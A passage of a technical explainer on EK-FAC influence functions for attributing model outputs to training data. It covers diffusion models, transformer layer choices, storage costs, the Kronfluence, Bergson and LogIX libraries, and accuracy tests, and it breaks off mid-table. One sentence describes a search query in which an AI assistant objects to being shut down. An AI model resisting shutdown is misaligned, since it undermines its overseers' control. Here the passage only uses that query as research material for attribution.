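CLIP similarity compares images by their representations in a separate vision model. TRAK uses the empirical Fisher with randomly projected gradients. D-TRAK is a variant that replaces the training loss with the squared size of the network's output. This change has no theoretical justification, and earlier researchers chose it because it raised the LDS. The last row uses a single retrained model to predict the average over several models trained on the same subset, which gives an idea of how much random variation between training runs limits the score.

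EK-FAC has the highest LDS of the attribution methods on all three datasets, and its advantage is far larger with the default damping than with tuned damping. The default results matter more in practice because tuning the damping on the LDS requires retraining many models.

A second test removed the most influential training images and retrained the model. On CIFAR-2, removing the top 10 per cent as ranked by EK-FAC raised the loss on the generated images by 0.0044, compared with 0.0037 when D-TRAK ranked the images and 0.0022 when the images were random. The difference between EK-FAC and D-TRAK is about the size of the standard errors.

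The study also varied the curvature approximation on CIFAR-2, with these LDS values:

| Curvature and form | K-FAC | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|
| $G_{\text{model}}$, expand | 0.206 | 0.267 |
| $G_{\text{model}}$, reduce | 0.075 | 0.188 |
| Empirical Fisher, expand | 0.176 | 0.252 |
| Empirical Fisher, reduce | 0.062 | not tested |

The choice between expand and reduce matters much more here than it did in training. The eigenvalue correction improves every version tested, most of all the reduce form. Replacing $G_{\text{model}}$ with the empirical Fisher makes little difference in the expand form, which avoids the shortage of nonzero eigenvalues by treating every noise draw as a separate case. These results suggest that better curvature approximations give better attribution, but the researchers did not measure how close each approximation was to the exact matrix.

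Averaging over noise makes the method slow. The CIFAR-10 experiments used 250 noise samples per image. Computing the factors, a one-time step, took 35 hours on one A100 graphics processor, and computing the training gradients for 200 queries took almost six more hours. TRAK took about 15 hours in total.

Influence functions did less well at predicting how a group of training images affects the probability of generating a given picture, which is the question that matters most for copyright. That probability is hard to compute, so the researchers used the ELBO, a standard lower bound on its logarithm. On CIFAR-2, the LDS for the ELBO was only 0.136. It rose to 0.271 when they computed the scores from the gradient of the ordinary diffusion loss, even though that isn't the gradient of the ELBO. They found that losses at high noise levels often predict changes at lower levels well, sometimes better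 than the losses at those levels do, but this doesn't explain why the mismatched gradient gives better results.

The scores also predicted too often that removing a group of training images would lower the loss on a generated image, when removal mostly raised it. For large enough training sets, the probability of generating a given image stayed nearly constant whichever half of the data the researchers removed, leaving little variation for any attribution method to predict. The researchers consider the scores useful for exploring a model's behaviour and curating data, but not yet accurate enough for copyright disputes.

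## Large transformers: the restriction to MLP layers and the cost of the factors

A transformer alternates attention layers with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately. Grosse and colleagues fitted EK-FAC to four language models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters, but they covered only the two weight matrices in each MLP layer. They treated the attention, embedding and normalisation parameters as fixed. Their scores therefore estimate the effect of reweighting a training sequence when only the MLP weights can change.

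They restricted the method to MLP layers for simplicity. They argue that this should do little harm because MLP layers contain most of a transformer's parameters and because Meng, Bau and colleagues located factual knowledge there in 2022. They concede that the restriction "probably misses some patterns of influence" that pass through the other parameters.

The first reason depends on the architecture. In the usual design, with vectors of size $d$, each attention layer has four $d\times d$ matrices and each MLP layer has two matrices of $4d^2$ entries, so the MLP layers hold two thirds of the attention and MLP weights. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, used models of 67 million parameters whose MLP layers are no wider than the rest of the network. In these models, the MLP layers hold only about 14 per cent of all parameters, and the embeddings hold more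 than half. Dai and colleagues also fitted EK-FAC to the attention matrices, but not to the embeddings.

The second reason covers only queries about facts. Grosse and colleagues also studied role-playing, translation and mathematics, which may depend more on attention.

### Fitting attention layers too

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) keeps the MLP restriction on the ground that EK-FAC is not properly defined for attention layers. The computation nevertheless applies to them unchanged. An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by query, key, value and output matrices, so the pseudo-gradient of each matrix is a sum of outer products over tokens, as in an MLP layer.

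But the approximation may be worse for attention layers. An attention head compares tokens through the product of its query and key matrices, so doubling one and halving the other leaves the model's output unchanged. If each matrix has its own block, EK-FAC misses that a change in one can offset a change in the other, just as the block-diagonal approximation did in the network with two weights. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) therefore puts a head's query and key weights in one block. This fits the Kronecker form because both matrices receive the same input, so stacking them leaves $A$ unchanged, and $S$ then includes the correlations between their pseudo-gradients. MLP layers have a milder version of the same problem. Doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weights out of it also leaves the output unchanged.

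Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the restriction to MLP layers most directly, in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*. They used a small transformer with 1.18 million MLP parameters and 0.39 million attention parameters. For each of ten queries, they compared EK-FAC's ranking of 500 training examples with a reference ranking from conjugate gradient, an iterative solver. The mean rank correlation was 0.612 with the attention matrices and 0.523 without them, a difference about as large as the standard deviation across queries. Leaving out attention cut the time to score the 500 examples from 3.6 to 2.6 seconds, but reduced the one-time fitting only from 1.17 to 1.14 hours.

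Leaving out the attention parameters lowers the correlation from 0.612 to 0.523, a relative drop of 14.5 per cent. Bao and colleagues conclude from this that attention contributes only 14.5 per cent of the total influence, but the drop measures how much worse the ranking becomes without attention, not the share of influence that passes through it.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo et al., 2026) compared subsets of layers for finding the fine-tuning examples that cause bad behaviour in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. EK-FAC on the attention layers alone worked about as well as on the MLP layers or a mixture of the two, and took much less memory. Skipping layers at regular intervals mostly kept correlations above 0.9, although they fell to between 0.6 and 0.7 on two datasets when the gaps were large. For this task, leaving out either the attention layers or the MLP layers therefore makes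 little difference to the results. The fine-tuning trained only small matrices added to the model, so this may not hold for pretraining.

Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, reach a compatible result with simpler influence methods than EK-FAC. They added noise to the training data of language models, removed the examples with harmful influence scores, and retrained. Scores from the middle attention layers worked better than scores from the embeddings, which earlier research had recommended.

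Some influence depends on the attention weights, which an MLP-only fit leaves out. Chen and colleagues studied induction heads, attention heads that continue a pattern by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying the token that followed it. They computed EK-FAC influence within individual heads of models with 14 to 160 million parameters, then repeated part of the training. Removing the most influential samples, at most 10 per cent of the data, delayed or weakened the emergence of the heads, and duplicating those samples sped it up. Doing the same with random samples had little effect.

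Grosse and colleagues warned that influence functions cannot model the formation of induction heads, because the Gauss-Newton Hessian linearises the network, while forming the heads requires several matrices to change together in a nonlinear way. Chen and colleagues show that influence scores can still identify data that affects how fast the heads form, although the heads eventually reached similar strength with or without the influential samples.

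### Storing the factors

EK-FAC's matrices take up several times as much space as the weights they describe. For a layer with $M$ inputs and $P$ outputs, one has to store the eigenvectors $Q_A$ and $Q_S$ and the eigenvalues $\Lambda$. Relative to the layer's $MP$ weights, the extra storage is

$$\frac{M^2+P^2+MP}{MP}=\frac MP+\frac PM+1.$$

An MLP layer typically widens each token's vector by a factor of four and then narrows it again. With $M=4{,}096$ and $P=16{,}384$, the first of its two matrices has 67.1 million weights and needs the following storage:

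| Matrix | Size | Entries (millions) | Multiple of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Q_A$ | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 | 0.25 |
| $Q_S$ | 16,384 × 16,384 | 268.4 | 4 |
| $\Lambda$ | 16,384 × 4,096 | 67.1 | 1 |
| Total | | 352.3 | 5.25 |

At four bytes per number, the factors for the first matrix take up 1.4 gigabytes, on top of 0.27 gigabytes for the weights. The second matrix, which narrows the vector, needs the same amount, with the sizes of $Q_A$ and $Q_S$ swapped. If a 52-billion-parameter model has the usual proportions, its MLP layers have about 35 billion weights, and their factors take up roughly 700 gigabytes.

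EK-FAC's extra storage, relative to the size of the weight matrix, is smallest for square matrices, at 3 times the matrix's size. Attention matrices are usually square, so they need less extra storage per weight than MLP matrices. In the usual transformer design, fitting the attention layers as well as the MLP layers covers 50 per cent more weights and increases the extra storage by about 29 per cent.

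### Splitting each factor in two

To save memory on the 52-billion-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues divided each layer's inputs into two halves, did the same with its outputs, and set all correlations between halves to zero:

$$A\approx\begin{pmatrix}A_1&0\\0&A_2\end{pmatrix},\qquad S\approx\begin{pmatrix}S_1&0\\0&S_2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each small block has a quarter of the entries of the full factor, so the two together take half the space. The eigenvectors also split into blocks, and computing them takes about a quarter as many operations. $\Lambda$ stays the same size, so the extra storage in the example above falls only from 5.25 to 3.125 times the weights.

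Since each half of the inputs pairs with each half of the outputs, the split cuts the layer's curvature matrix into four separate blocks. (Grosse and colleagues count two.) It also removes half the entries of each factor, and the units inside an MLP layer have no natural order, so strongly correlated units may well end up in different halves. Suppose that two inputs have

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},$$

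and that the layer has a single output with $S=1$. The curvature is then 3 along $(1,1)$ and 1 along $(1,-1)$. If the two inputs fall in different halves, the split replaces $A$ with $\mathrm{diag}(2,2)$, so both directions get a curvature of 2. Eigenvalue correction cannot repair this, because the new eigenvectors lie along the individual weights.

Grosse and colleagues tested the effect of splitting on the 810-million-parameter model. Over five queries, they found that it caused a "slight decrease in correlation" with the scores from full EK-FAC and used substantially less memory. The test measures agreement with full EK-FAC rather than with the PBRF, and it doesn't show how much accuracy is lost in the much larger model that required splitting.

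The fitted factors also don't reduce the compute needed to calculate gradients for the training sequences. Computing them for a whole pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining, so Grosse and colleagues searched only part of the corpus. They either reused each gradient for many queries or first selected sequences by their word overlap with the query.

### Dividing a score among layers

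Because EK-FAC sets the curvature between layers to zero, an influence score is a sum with one term per layer:

$$\mathcal I_f(z_m)\approx-\sum_\ell\nabla_\ell f^\top(\hat G_\ell+\lambda_\ell I)^{-1}\nabla_\ell L(z_m),$$

where $\nabla_\ell$ is the gradient with respect to the weights of layer $\ell$ and $\hat G_\ell$ is that layer's EK-FAC block. (Strictly, each weight matrix has its own block, and one adds up the terms for the matrices in a layer.)

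Grosse and colleagues divided the 52-billion-parameter model into nine groups of layers and computed these terms for 50 queries, with the 500 most influential sequences for each. On average, the influence was almost evenly spread over the nine groups. Individual queries differed a great deal:

- For memorised quotations and simple facts, such as the composition of water, influence was concentrated in the upper layers.
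- For mathematics, programming and translation, it was concentrated in the middle layers.
- For role-playing, most of it was in the middle layers, with some in the lower and upper ones.

The 810-million-parameter model had roughly similar patterns, but less consistently.

They also took the 10,000 highest-scoring sequences for a query and ranked them again using only the lower, middle or upper third of the layers. For a query that completes "Inflation is often measured using" with "the Consumer Price Index", the top sequences for the lower and upper thirds both contain that name. The top sequence for the middle third does not, but it discusses several other economic indicators. Many earlier studies computed influence from the last layer alone to save time, and would have missed sequences like this one.

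These layer shares depend on the assumption that makes them possible. In the exact inverse, some terms link the gradient in one layer to the gradient in another, and they belong to neither layer alone. In the earlier network with two weights, the exact score at $\lambda=1$ was 0.67 and the block-diagonal score was 1. The exact inverse is

$$(G+\lambda I)^{-1}=\frac13\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

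With both gradients equal to $(1,1)$, as before, each layer contributes 0.67 to the exact score and the cross-layer terms contribute $-0.67$ in total, ignoring the overall sign. The block-diagonal approximation gives each layer 0.5. The score appears to split cleanly in half only because the approximation drops the cross-layer terms, whose total is as large in magnitude as either layer's contribution.

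The damping also evens out the layers' shares, because $\lambda_\ell$ is proportional to the layer's mean eigenvalue. If all the gradients in one layer were ten times larger, its eigenvalues and damping would both be 100 times larger, and its term in the sum would stay the same. This makes an even average less surprising. The differences between queries are better evidence that layers play different roles, since the same curvature and damping apply to every query.

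Vitel and Chhabra raise a separate objection to adding or averaging the layers' scores. A few layers with large scores can dominate the result, and scores with opposite signs can cancel. In their experiments, combining each layer's ranking of the examples often detected harmful data better than averaging the scores. Combined rankings may be useful for filtering data, but they do not estimate how much an output would change.

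### Tracing a fine-tuned model's answers to pretraining data

Grosse and colleagues analysed only pretrained models, but most people use fine-tuned ones. Bao and colleagues extended EK-FAC influence to cover both pretraining and fine-tuning. The ordinary influence formula can fail for fine-tuned models because it needs their pretraining loss, which is undefined if fine-tuning replaced the output layer, for example to turn a language model into a classifier.

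Their derivation assumes that fine-tuning keeps the parameters close to the pretrained ones, $\theta^{\text{pt}}$:

$$\theta^{\text{ft}}=\arg\min_\theta\;L_{\text{ft}}(\theta)+\frac\alpha2\|\theta-\theta^{\text{pt}}\|^2.$$

Giving a pretraining example $z$ extra weight shifts $\theta^{\text{pt}}$, as in ordinary influence functions, and the penalty then shifts the fine-tuned parameters too. Setting the gradient of the fine-tuning objective to zero and differentiating shows that the fine-tuned parameters move by $\alpha(H_{\text{ft}}+\alpha I)^{-1}$ times the shift in $\theta^{\text{pt}}$. In a direction where the fine-tuning loss has curvature $\mu$, a fraction $\alpha/(\mu+\alpha)$ of the shift remains. Fine-tuning therefore reduces the effect of pretraining data mainly in directions that matter to the fine-tuning task.

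Replacing both Hessians with damped Gauss-Newton matrices, absorbing the $\alpha$ inside the inverse into the damping and dropping the constant in front gives

$$\mathcal I_f(z)\propto-\nabla f(\theta^{\text{ft}})^\top(G_{\text{ft}}+\lambda_{\text{ft}}I)^{-1}(G_{\text{pt}}+\lambda_{\text{pt}}I)^{-1}\nabla L_{\text{pt}}(z,\theta^{\text{pt}}).$$

This requires two EK-FAC fits, one for each model on its own training data, which doubles the storage. Bao and colleagues fitted the MLP matrices and the attention matrices, with separate query, key and value blocks for every head. They left out the embeddings, the normalisation parameters and the output layer.

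Real fine-tuning usually includes no such penalty, so Bao and colleagues checked how far the parameters move. In two pairs of models, they moved by at most 8 per cent of the size of the pretrained weights. With $\alpha=10^{-4}$, the penalty would add 0.018 to a fine-tuning loss of 1.61 in one pair and 0.005 to a loss of 0.82 in the other. The penalty is therefore small, but the derivation also requires the fine-tuned parameters to minimise the penalised loss, which a small distance does not establish.

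Bao and colleagues tested the formula on BLOOM-560m and its fine-tuned version, BLOOMZ-560m. Given a question such as where a certain person was born, the method had to find sentences stating the answer. For each question, it ranked a few hundred candidates, made up of the correct sentences, 100 with high word overlap, 100 random ones with the same answer and 100 other random ones. With damping of $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-8}$, the two-stage formula did better than word overlap, similarity of internal representations, a plain dot product of gradients and ordinary EK-FAC influence on the fine-tuned model. With damping of $10^{-4}$, its advantage over ordinary influence and the dot product was small, as one would expect when the damping outweighs most of the curvature. Even the best results were far from perfect. The test measures whether the method finds sentences that state the fact, which may not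 be the sentences the model learned it from. Bao and colleagues did not check this by retraining without the top-ranked sentences.

The largest model Bao and colleagues tried was dolly-v2-3b, with about 3 billion parameters. When prompted with a question about where fortune cookies originated, it generated the answer "China". The Wikipedia article with the highest influence score was about fortune cookies, but it traces them to Japanese immigrants in the United States. They had already narrowed the candidates to articles similar in meaning to the question, so a relevant article at the top is weak evidence that the influence scores work.

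## Open-source implementations

Kronfluence is a PyTorch package that computes influence scores with K-FAC or EK-FAC, following the method of Grosse and colleagues. Its README lists Juhan Bae, Omkar Dige and Adil Asif as the main contributors. Bae also co-wrote the Grosse study.

The PyPI page for Kronfluence 0.0.2, *Influence Functions with (Eigenvalue-corrected) Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, carried a warning that the package had not reached its first stable release. By July 2024 the README no longer included this warning, according to the copy on Ecosyste.ms' *Kronfluence* page. That page dates the last change to the original repository to 17 July 2024, but its data end on 25 July, so they don't show whether maintenance continued. The package was still usable in 2026, when Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own library in *Bergson*. They used Kronfluence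 to run EK-FAC on a 14-billion-parameter model on one machine with eight A100 GPUs.

### From a trained model to scores

The README's example is an MNIST digit classifier with four fully connected layers and 2.9 million weights. The user supplies the trained model, the data and a "task", which defines the training loss and the measured quantity $f$, such as the loss on a test image. `prepare_model` wraps the layers so that Kronfluence can record their activations and gradients. Then `fit_all_factors` runs the three fitting stages of EK-FAC, and `compute_pairwise_scores` scores every training example against every query. The table shows what each stage produces, ignoring bias terms.

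| Stage | Output | Numbers in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance | $A$ and $S$ for each layer | 6.9 million |
| Eigendecomposition | $Q_A$ and $Q_S$ for each layer | 6.9 million |
| Corrected eigenvalues | $\Lambda$ for each layer | 2.9 million |
| Pairwise scores | One score per query and training example | 600 million for 10,000 queries |
| Self-influence scores | One score per training example | 60,000 |

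Scoring needs only the eigenvectors and $\Lambda$, which together hold 9.8 million numbers. The full curvature matrix would hold about 8.5 trillion.

Anyone who copies the example should change the line that loads the queries. It loads the MNIST training set again, so the example computes 3.6 billion scores of training images against each other, which take up 14 gigabytes at four bytes each.

Kronfluence saves the factors under a name so later runs can reuse them. It doesn't store the training gradients, though, so each new batch of queries needs another pass over the training data.

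A self-influence score puts the training example's own gradient in place of the query gradient:

$$\nabla L(z_m)^\top(\hat G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z_m).$$

It is high when an example pushes hard in directions that the rest of the data barely constrain, as a mislabelled image often does.

The software may also leave out the minus sign in the influence formula, which reverses the sign of the scores. Bergson's *Influence Functions & Preconditioners* page, for instance, defines the score without it, so a positive score means that extra weight on the training example would lower $f$. A lower $f$ is better if $f$ is the loss on a correct answer, and worse if $f$ is the answer's log-probability.

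### Settings that change the scores

Some settings, such as the batch size, mainly affect speed and memory. Others change which quantity the package computes, or how accurately.

The training loss must use sampled labels when fitting the factors and true labels when computing the training gradients. A task that uses true labels for both still runs, but it fits the empirical Fisher. The general-purpose curvature package curvlinops has explicit options to sample labels, use the true ones, or compute the exact average over all possible labels. The exact average removes the sampling noise but takes one backward pass per output, or 10 passes for the digit classifier and about 50,000 for GPT-2.

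According to Bergson's *Limitations* page, scores are sensitive to damping in some toy models, "although not obviously so at GPT-2 scale and above". However, damping made a large difference in Bao and colleagues' tests on a model with 560 million parameters, so larger models can be sensitive too.

The effect of a fixed $\lambda$ also depends on how the user scales the loss. If the loss averages over 512 tokens instead of summing, the same $\lambda$ is 262,144 times as large relative to the estimated curvature. Setting $\lambda$ to a fraction of the mean eigenvalue avoids this problem.

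Fitting on too few examples leaves some directions without any measured curvature. The hidden layers of the digit classifier have 1,024 inputs, so 500 images leave at least 524 input patterns with an eigenvalue of zero. This makes examples outside the fitting sample look more influential than those inside it. Take a layer with two inputs and one output, where half the examples have $a=(1,0)$, half have $a=(0,1)$, and every pseudo-gradient is $\pm1$. With $\lambda=0.1$ and a training gradient of 1 on the active weight, the self-influence scores are:

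| Examples used for fitting | Score for $a=(1,0)$ | Score for $a=(0,1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Only $a=(1,0)$ | 0.91 | 10 |

In this case, measuring the corrected eigenvalues on a new sample containing both kinds of example would fix the scores, even if the eigenvectors came from only the first kind.

Numerical precision mostly affects the small eigenvalues. Suppose a layer has one output with $S=1$ and two inputs that are almost always equal:

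$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.999\\0.999&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

A 2×2 matrix with ones on the diagonal and 0.999 off the diagonal has eigenvalues 1.999 and 0.001. bfloat16, a 16-bit format often used in training, rounds 0.999 to 1, which makes the smaller eigenvalue zero. With damping $\lambda=0.0001$, K-FAC makes the response in that direction 11 times too large. The rounding doesn't change the eigenvectors here, so EK-FAC recovers the right curvature if it measures the eigenvalues at higher precision. Quirke and colleagues note that the effect of reduced gradient precision on accuracy is not well characterised.

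Kronfluence can also compress query gradients. After multiplying a query gradient by the inverse curvature, it can replace the resulting matrix with a low-rank approximation that keeps only the largest components of its singular value decomposition. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, 32 components take 655,360 numbers instead of 67.1 million, so about a hundred times as many queries fit in memory. Grosse and colleagues found that the scores stay highly correlated with the uncompressed ones, according to appliedAI's *llm influences with ekfac*, a summary of their work. Individual scores can still be inaccurate. For example, if the matrix is $\mathrm{diag}(10,3)$ and the package keeps one component, a training example whose gradient is 1 on the last weight and zero elsewhere scores 0 instead of 3.

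### Models with other kinds of layers

Kronfluence supports only PyTorch's `nn.Linear` and `nn.Conv2d` layers, so it treats embeddings, normalisation parameters and any custom layers as fixed. It supports attention projection matrices when the model stores them as `nn.Linear` layers.

Whether a library can handle a layer directly depends on how the model's code stores the weights, even when the mathematics is the same. The standard Hugging Face version of GPT-2 stores its weight matrices in a class called `Conv1D`, which does the same job as a linear layer. Bergson tracks this class directly, while a Kronfluence user must first convert the layers to `nn.Linear`.

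Recent mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel MLP blocks (the experts), often store all the experts' weights in one fused array. Quirke and colleagues report that neither Kronfluence nor Bergson tracks the experts in this layout, nor the router that assigns tokens to them. Both packages work on older layouts with a separate linear layer for each expert. Since the experts usually hold most of the model's parameters, a run on the fused layout can finish normally and still leave out most of them.

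Quirke and colleagues found that Kronfluence's helper function for splitting a model across processors fails when some parameters are frozen, as they are in most fine-tuning with small added matrices. They split the model with a different library.

### Bergson's choice of curvature matrices

The non-profit research group EleutherAI maintains Bergson, and EleutherAI's *Bergson* page on PyPI lists Lucia Quirke as the contact. The group released version 2.4.0 in October 2026. EK-FAC is one of several ways in which the library can estimate curvature:

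| Option | What it uses for each layer |
|---|---|
| Gradient second moment | The average outer product of the gradient with itself |
| K-FAC | $A\otimes S$ |
| Trace-restricted K-FAC | A Kronecker product whose trace matches the total curvature |
| EK-FAC | K-FAC's eigenvectors with measured eigenvalues |
| Shampoo | A Kronecker product built from the averages of $V^\top V$ and $VV^\top$, where $V$ is the gradient matrix |
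| Optimizer state | One number per weight, the running average of its squared gradient during training |

The gradient second moment includes every interaction within a layer, but the full matrix is far too large for most layers. Bergson can make it smaller by first shrinking the gradients with a random projection. At 1,024 numbers per layer, a size Quirke and colleagues used for a related method, the matrix has about a million entries.

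Trace-restricted K-FAC corrects the total curvature (the trace), which plain K-FAC can get wrong. The individual eigenvalues can still be wrong, because each is the product of one eigenvalue from each Kronecker factor.

Shampoo, which like K-FAC began as an optimizer, can capture interactions between tokens that EK-FAC misses. Consider again the layer with inputs $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$ at two positions and one loss on the summed output. If $V$ is the pseudo-gradient of the whole sequence, it equals $\pm(2,1)$ when the output pseudo-gradient is $\pm1$, and

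$$V^\top V=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix},$$

which is the exact curvature block. EK-FAC's eigenvectors lay along the individual weights and missed the coupling, but Shampoo's lie along $(2,1)$ and $(1,-2)$. Bergson can apply eigenvalue correction to Shampoo as well as to K-FAC, so a user can change the eigenvectors and still measure the curvature along them.

For EK-FAC, Bergson works much like Kronfluence, holding the query gradients in memory and computing the uncompressed training gradients in a single pass. For methods that compress gradients, it can instead store the training gradients on disk and search them for each new query.

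Quirke and colleagues tested how large a model Bergson, Kronfluence and dattri could each handle on one machine with eight A100s. With EK-FAC, Bergson and Kronfluence both reached 14 billion parameters, while dattri reached 0.77 billion, and only after a patch that let it run on language models. With a plain dot product of gradients, Bergson reached 72 billion and Kronfluence 32 billion, so storing and computing the curvature factors probably limited them to 14 billion with EK-FAC. Dattri has the widest range of methods of the three, including LiSSA and conjugate gradient.

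### LogIX and projected gradients

Kronfluence's README recommends LogIX for even larger models or many queries. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, which Bae co-wrote, introduced LogIX. The library saves a compressed gradient for each training example, so later queries don't need another pass over the data.

The compression, called LoGra, uses the outer-product structure of the gradients. Each layer gets two small matrices with $k$ rows each, $R_A$ for the activations and $R_S$ for the gradients with respect to the pre-activations. A training gradient $V=\sum_t\delta_ta_t^\top$ becomes

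$$R_SVR_A^\top=\sum_t(R_S\delta_t)(R_Aa_t)^\top.$$

LogIX projects the activations and pre-activation gradients first and never forms $V$, as *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* explains. With $k=8$, a layer with 67.1 million weights needs 64 numbers per training example. The LogIX README gives compression ratios of 1,000 to 100,000, which correspond to $k$ from about 259 down to 26 for a layer of this size.

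Nautival (2026) reports in *Traceprop* that LogIX applies K-FAC-style statistics to these projected gradients, so its two factors are only $k\times k$. The README's example instead records the second moments of the projected gradients themselves. It records them during the ordinary backward pass on the training loss, so it uses the true labels and estimates an empirical Fisher.

Projecting before inverting can change the scores a great deal, because one projected direction can mix steep and flat ones. Suppose two weights have curvatures of 100 and 1, and the projection keeps only the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$. The curvature in that direction is 50.5. If the query and training gradients are both $(0,1)$, the exact product without damping is 1, but the projected product is $0.5/50.5\approx0.01$. A random projection preserves plain dot products of gradients on average, but it doesn't generally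 preserve products with an inverse matrix in between.

For its projections, LogIX by default uses the principal components of the activations and gradients, which it computes in a separate pass, but it can also use random matrices. Nautival compared the two on a small transformer with $k=8$. With tuned damping, random projections gave an LDS of 0.639 and principal components gave 0.629. Without tuning, the scores were 0.633 and 0.593. During fine-tuning of a model with a billion parameters, principal components added 148 per cent to the training time, compared with 11 per cent for random projections. Nautival's own tool, Traceprop, collects the same kinds of statistics during training and added 2.6 per cent.

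Nautival also found that LogIX's `watch` function freezes all parameters outside the layers it tracks. When LogIX runs during training, the model therefore trains fewer parameters than intended, without warning. The function that adds the projections calls `watch` again, so the user has to unfreeze the parameters after each call.

### How well the code has been checked

Tests against known answers matter for these packages because a mistake in the labels, the transposes or the scale of the loss produces plausible numbers and no error message. Nautival ran several such tests on Traceprop. Traceprop's per-example gradients had a cosine similarity of 1.000000 with those from automatic differentiation. The covariances matched a separate calculation to a relative tolerance of $10^{-6}$, and the final K-FAC products matched a direct evaluation of the formula to $10^{-8}$. These tests show that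 Traceprop computes its formula correctly in the projected space, but they don't measure the error from projecting.

Traceprop and LogIX differed in LDS by only 0.002 on the small transformer, with a confidence interval that included zero. Quirke and colleagues found that Bergson's LDS for EK-FAC was similar to published values, although they had to choose the batch size because the original paper did not give it. They also compared Bergson with Kronfluence and dattri on features and model size, but did not compare the libraries' scores on the same model.

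Similar LDS values are weak evidence that two programs compute the same thing, because the LDS ignores the overall scale of the scores, and errors in individual scores can average out over a random subset. For a stricter test, a user could take a small deep linear network with squared error, where K-FAC's layer blocks are exact, invert the exact blocks, and compare the resulting scores with those from Kronfluence or Bergson at the same damping. Dangel and colleagues provide PyTorch code to build on.

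## Accuracy against exact inverse-curvature products

Even a correct implementation of EK-FAC only approximates the exact product $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}v$. The error is hard to measure because nobody can compute the exact product for the large models on which people want to use EK-FAC. Researchers have instead compared EK-FAC with the PBRF and with slow iterative solvers, and have inverted the true matrix in networks of a few thousand parameters.

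### The PBRF test

Grosse and colleagues made the first of these comparisons to validate their method. They used two UCI regression datasets (Concrete and Energy), three image datasets (MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10), and their 810-million-parameter language model. The CIFAR-10 classifier was a ResNet-20, a convolutional network, and the other small networks were fully connected with two hidden layers.

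For each small network, they used the loss on a random test example as the quantity $f$. They estimated the influence of 500 random training examples on $f$ with EK-FAC, LiSSA and a plain dot product of gradients, which is equivalent to replacing $G$ with the identity matrix. They computed the reference values by minimising the PBRF objective with the Adam optimizer until it converged. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between each method's estimates and the PBRF, and averaged it over ten test examples. They were not confident that they could solve the PBRF objective accurately for the language model because of its size, so they approximated the solution with a large number of Adam steps and averaged over five queries.

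EK-FAC and LiSSA both had higher correlations than the gradient dot product on every task, so using the curvature matrix improves the estimates. On this measure, EK-FAC was "consistently competitive with LiSSA", the traditional solver.

EK-FAC and the gradient dot product returned visibly different search results. Grosse and colleagues searched 100,000 sequences with the 810-million-parameter model, using a query in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. EK-FAC's top result was a talk about Spartan warriors that shares the phrase "as long as possible" with the query, while the top result for the gradient dot product was instructions for a craft project.

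EK-FAC was also orders of magnitude faster than LiSSA over several queries, even counting the time to fit the factors. The size of this advantage depends on how long LiSSA runs. Grosse and colleagues set the number of LiSSA steps equal to the number of data points, so ten queries on a dataset of 40,000 examples would take 400,000 curvature products. Klochkov and Liu's estimates showed that far fewer steps can be enough with strong damping.

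A Pearson correlation over 500 random examples is a fairly coarse test. It is unaffected by any constant factor in the scores, and a few extreme values can dominate it. Influence scores do have extreme values. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 per cent of sequences, equivalent to five in a sample of 500, accounted for between 12 and 52 per cent of the total positive influence, depending on the query. A random sample is also unlikely to include the top results of a search through millions of sequences, which are the ones users read.

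### Inverting the true matrix in small networks

The PBRF test gives one number for the whole approximation. Hong and colleagues wanted to know which of the approximation's simplifications cause its error, and whether reducing that error improves attribution. They used fully connected networks with tanh activations and fewer than 10,000 parameters, small enough to compute every matrix exactly. The data were the Digits set, 1,797 images of handwritten digits with 8 by 8 pixels each. They used 1,617 images for training and 179 as queries.

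They compared five matrices, each of which simplifies the one before it:

1. The exact Hessian $H$.
2. The Gauss-Newton Hessian $G$, which drops the curvature of the network itself.
3. The exact layer blocks of $G$, with everything between layers set to zero.
4. EK-FAC, which replaces each block's eigenvectors with the Kronecker eigenbasis.
5. K-FAC, which also replaces the measured eigenvalues with products of the factors' eigenvalues.

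The LDS calculation used 100 random halves of the training set, with 50 networks trained on each from different random seeds, for a total of 5,000 retrained networks for every setting. Averaging over the seeds removes most of the random variation between training runs.

They also measured the error of each approximate inverse $\hat H^{-1}$ directly, using the training gradients $v_i$:

$$\text{error}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\frac{\|H\hat H^{-1}v_i-v_i\|^2}{\|v_i\|^2}.$$

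An exact inverse would have an error of 0, because multiplying a gradient by it and then by $H$ returns the same gradient. An approximate inverse that mapped every gradient to zero would have an error of 1. Hong and colleagues chose this check because $H$ was singular or nearly singular, which made its inverse an unreliable reference.

Closer approximations generally gave better attribution. The exact Hessian had the highest LDS, or about the same as $G$, followed by the layer blocks, EK-FAC and K-FAC. This result was not guaranteed, because the influence formula only roughly predicts the effects of retraining, so errors in the curvature might have made little difference.

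### Where the error comes from

The table divides the total gap between the exact Hessian and K-FAC among the four steps, for eight-layer networks trained for 10, 100 and 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data). For each stage of training, the first column gives each step's percentage of the added error, and the second gives its percentage of the total drop in LDS.

| Step | 10: error | 10: LDS | 100: error | 100: LDS | 1,000: error | 1,000: LDS |
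|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 3.5 | 71.6 | 2.6 | 19.4 | 0.04 | 5.2 |
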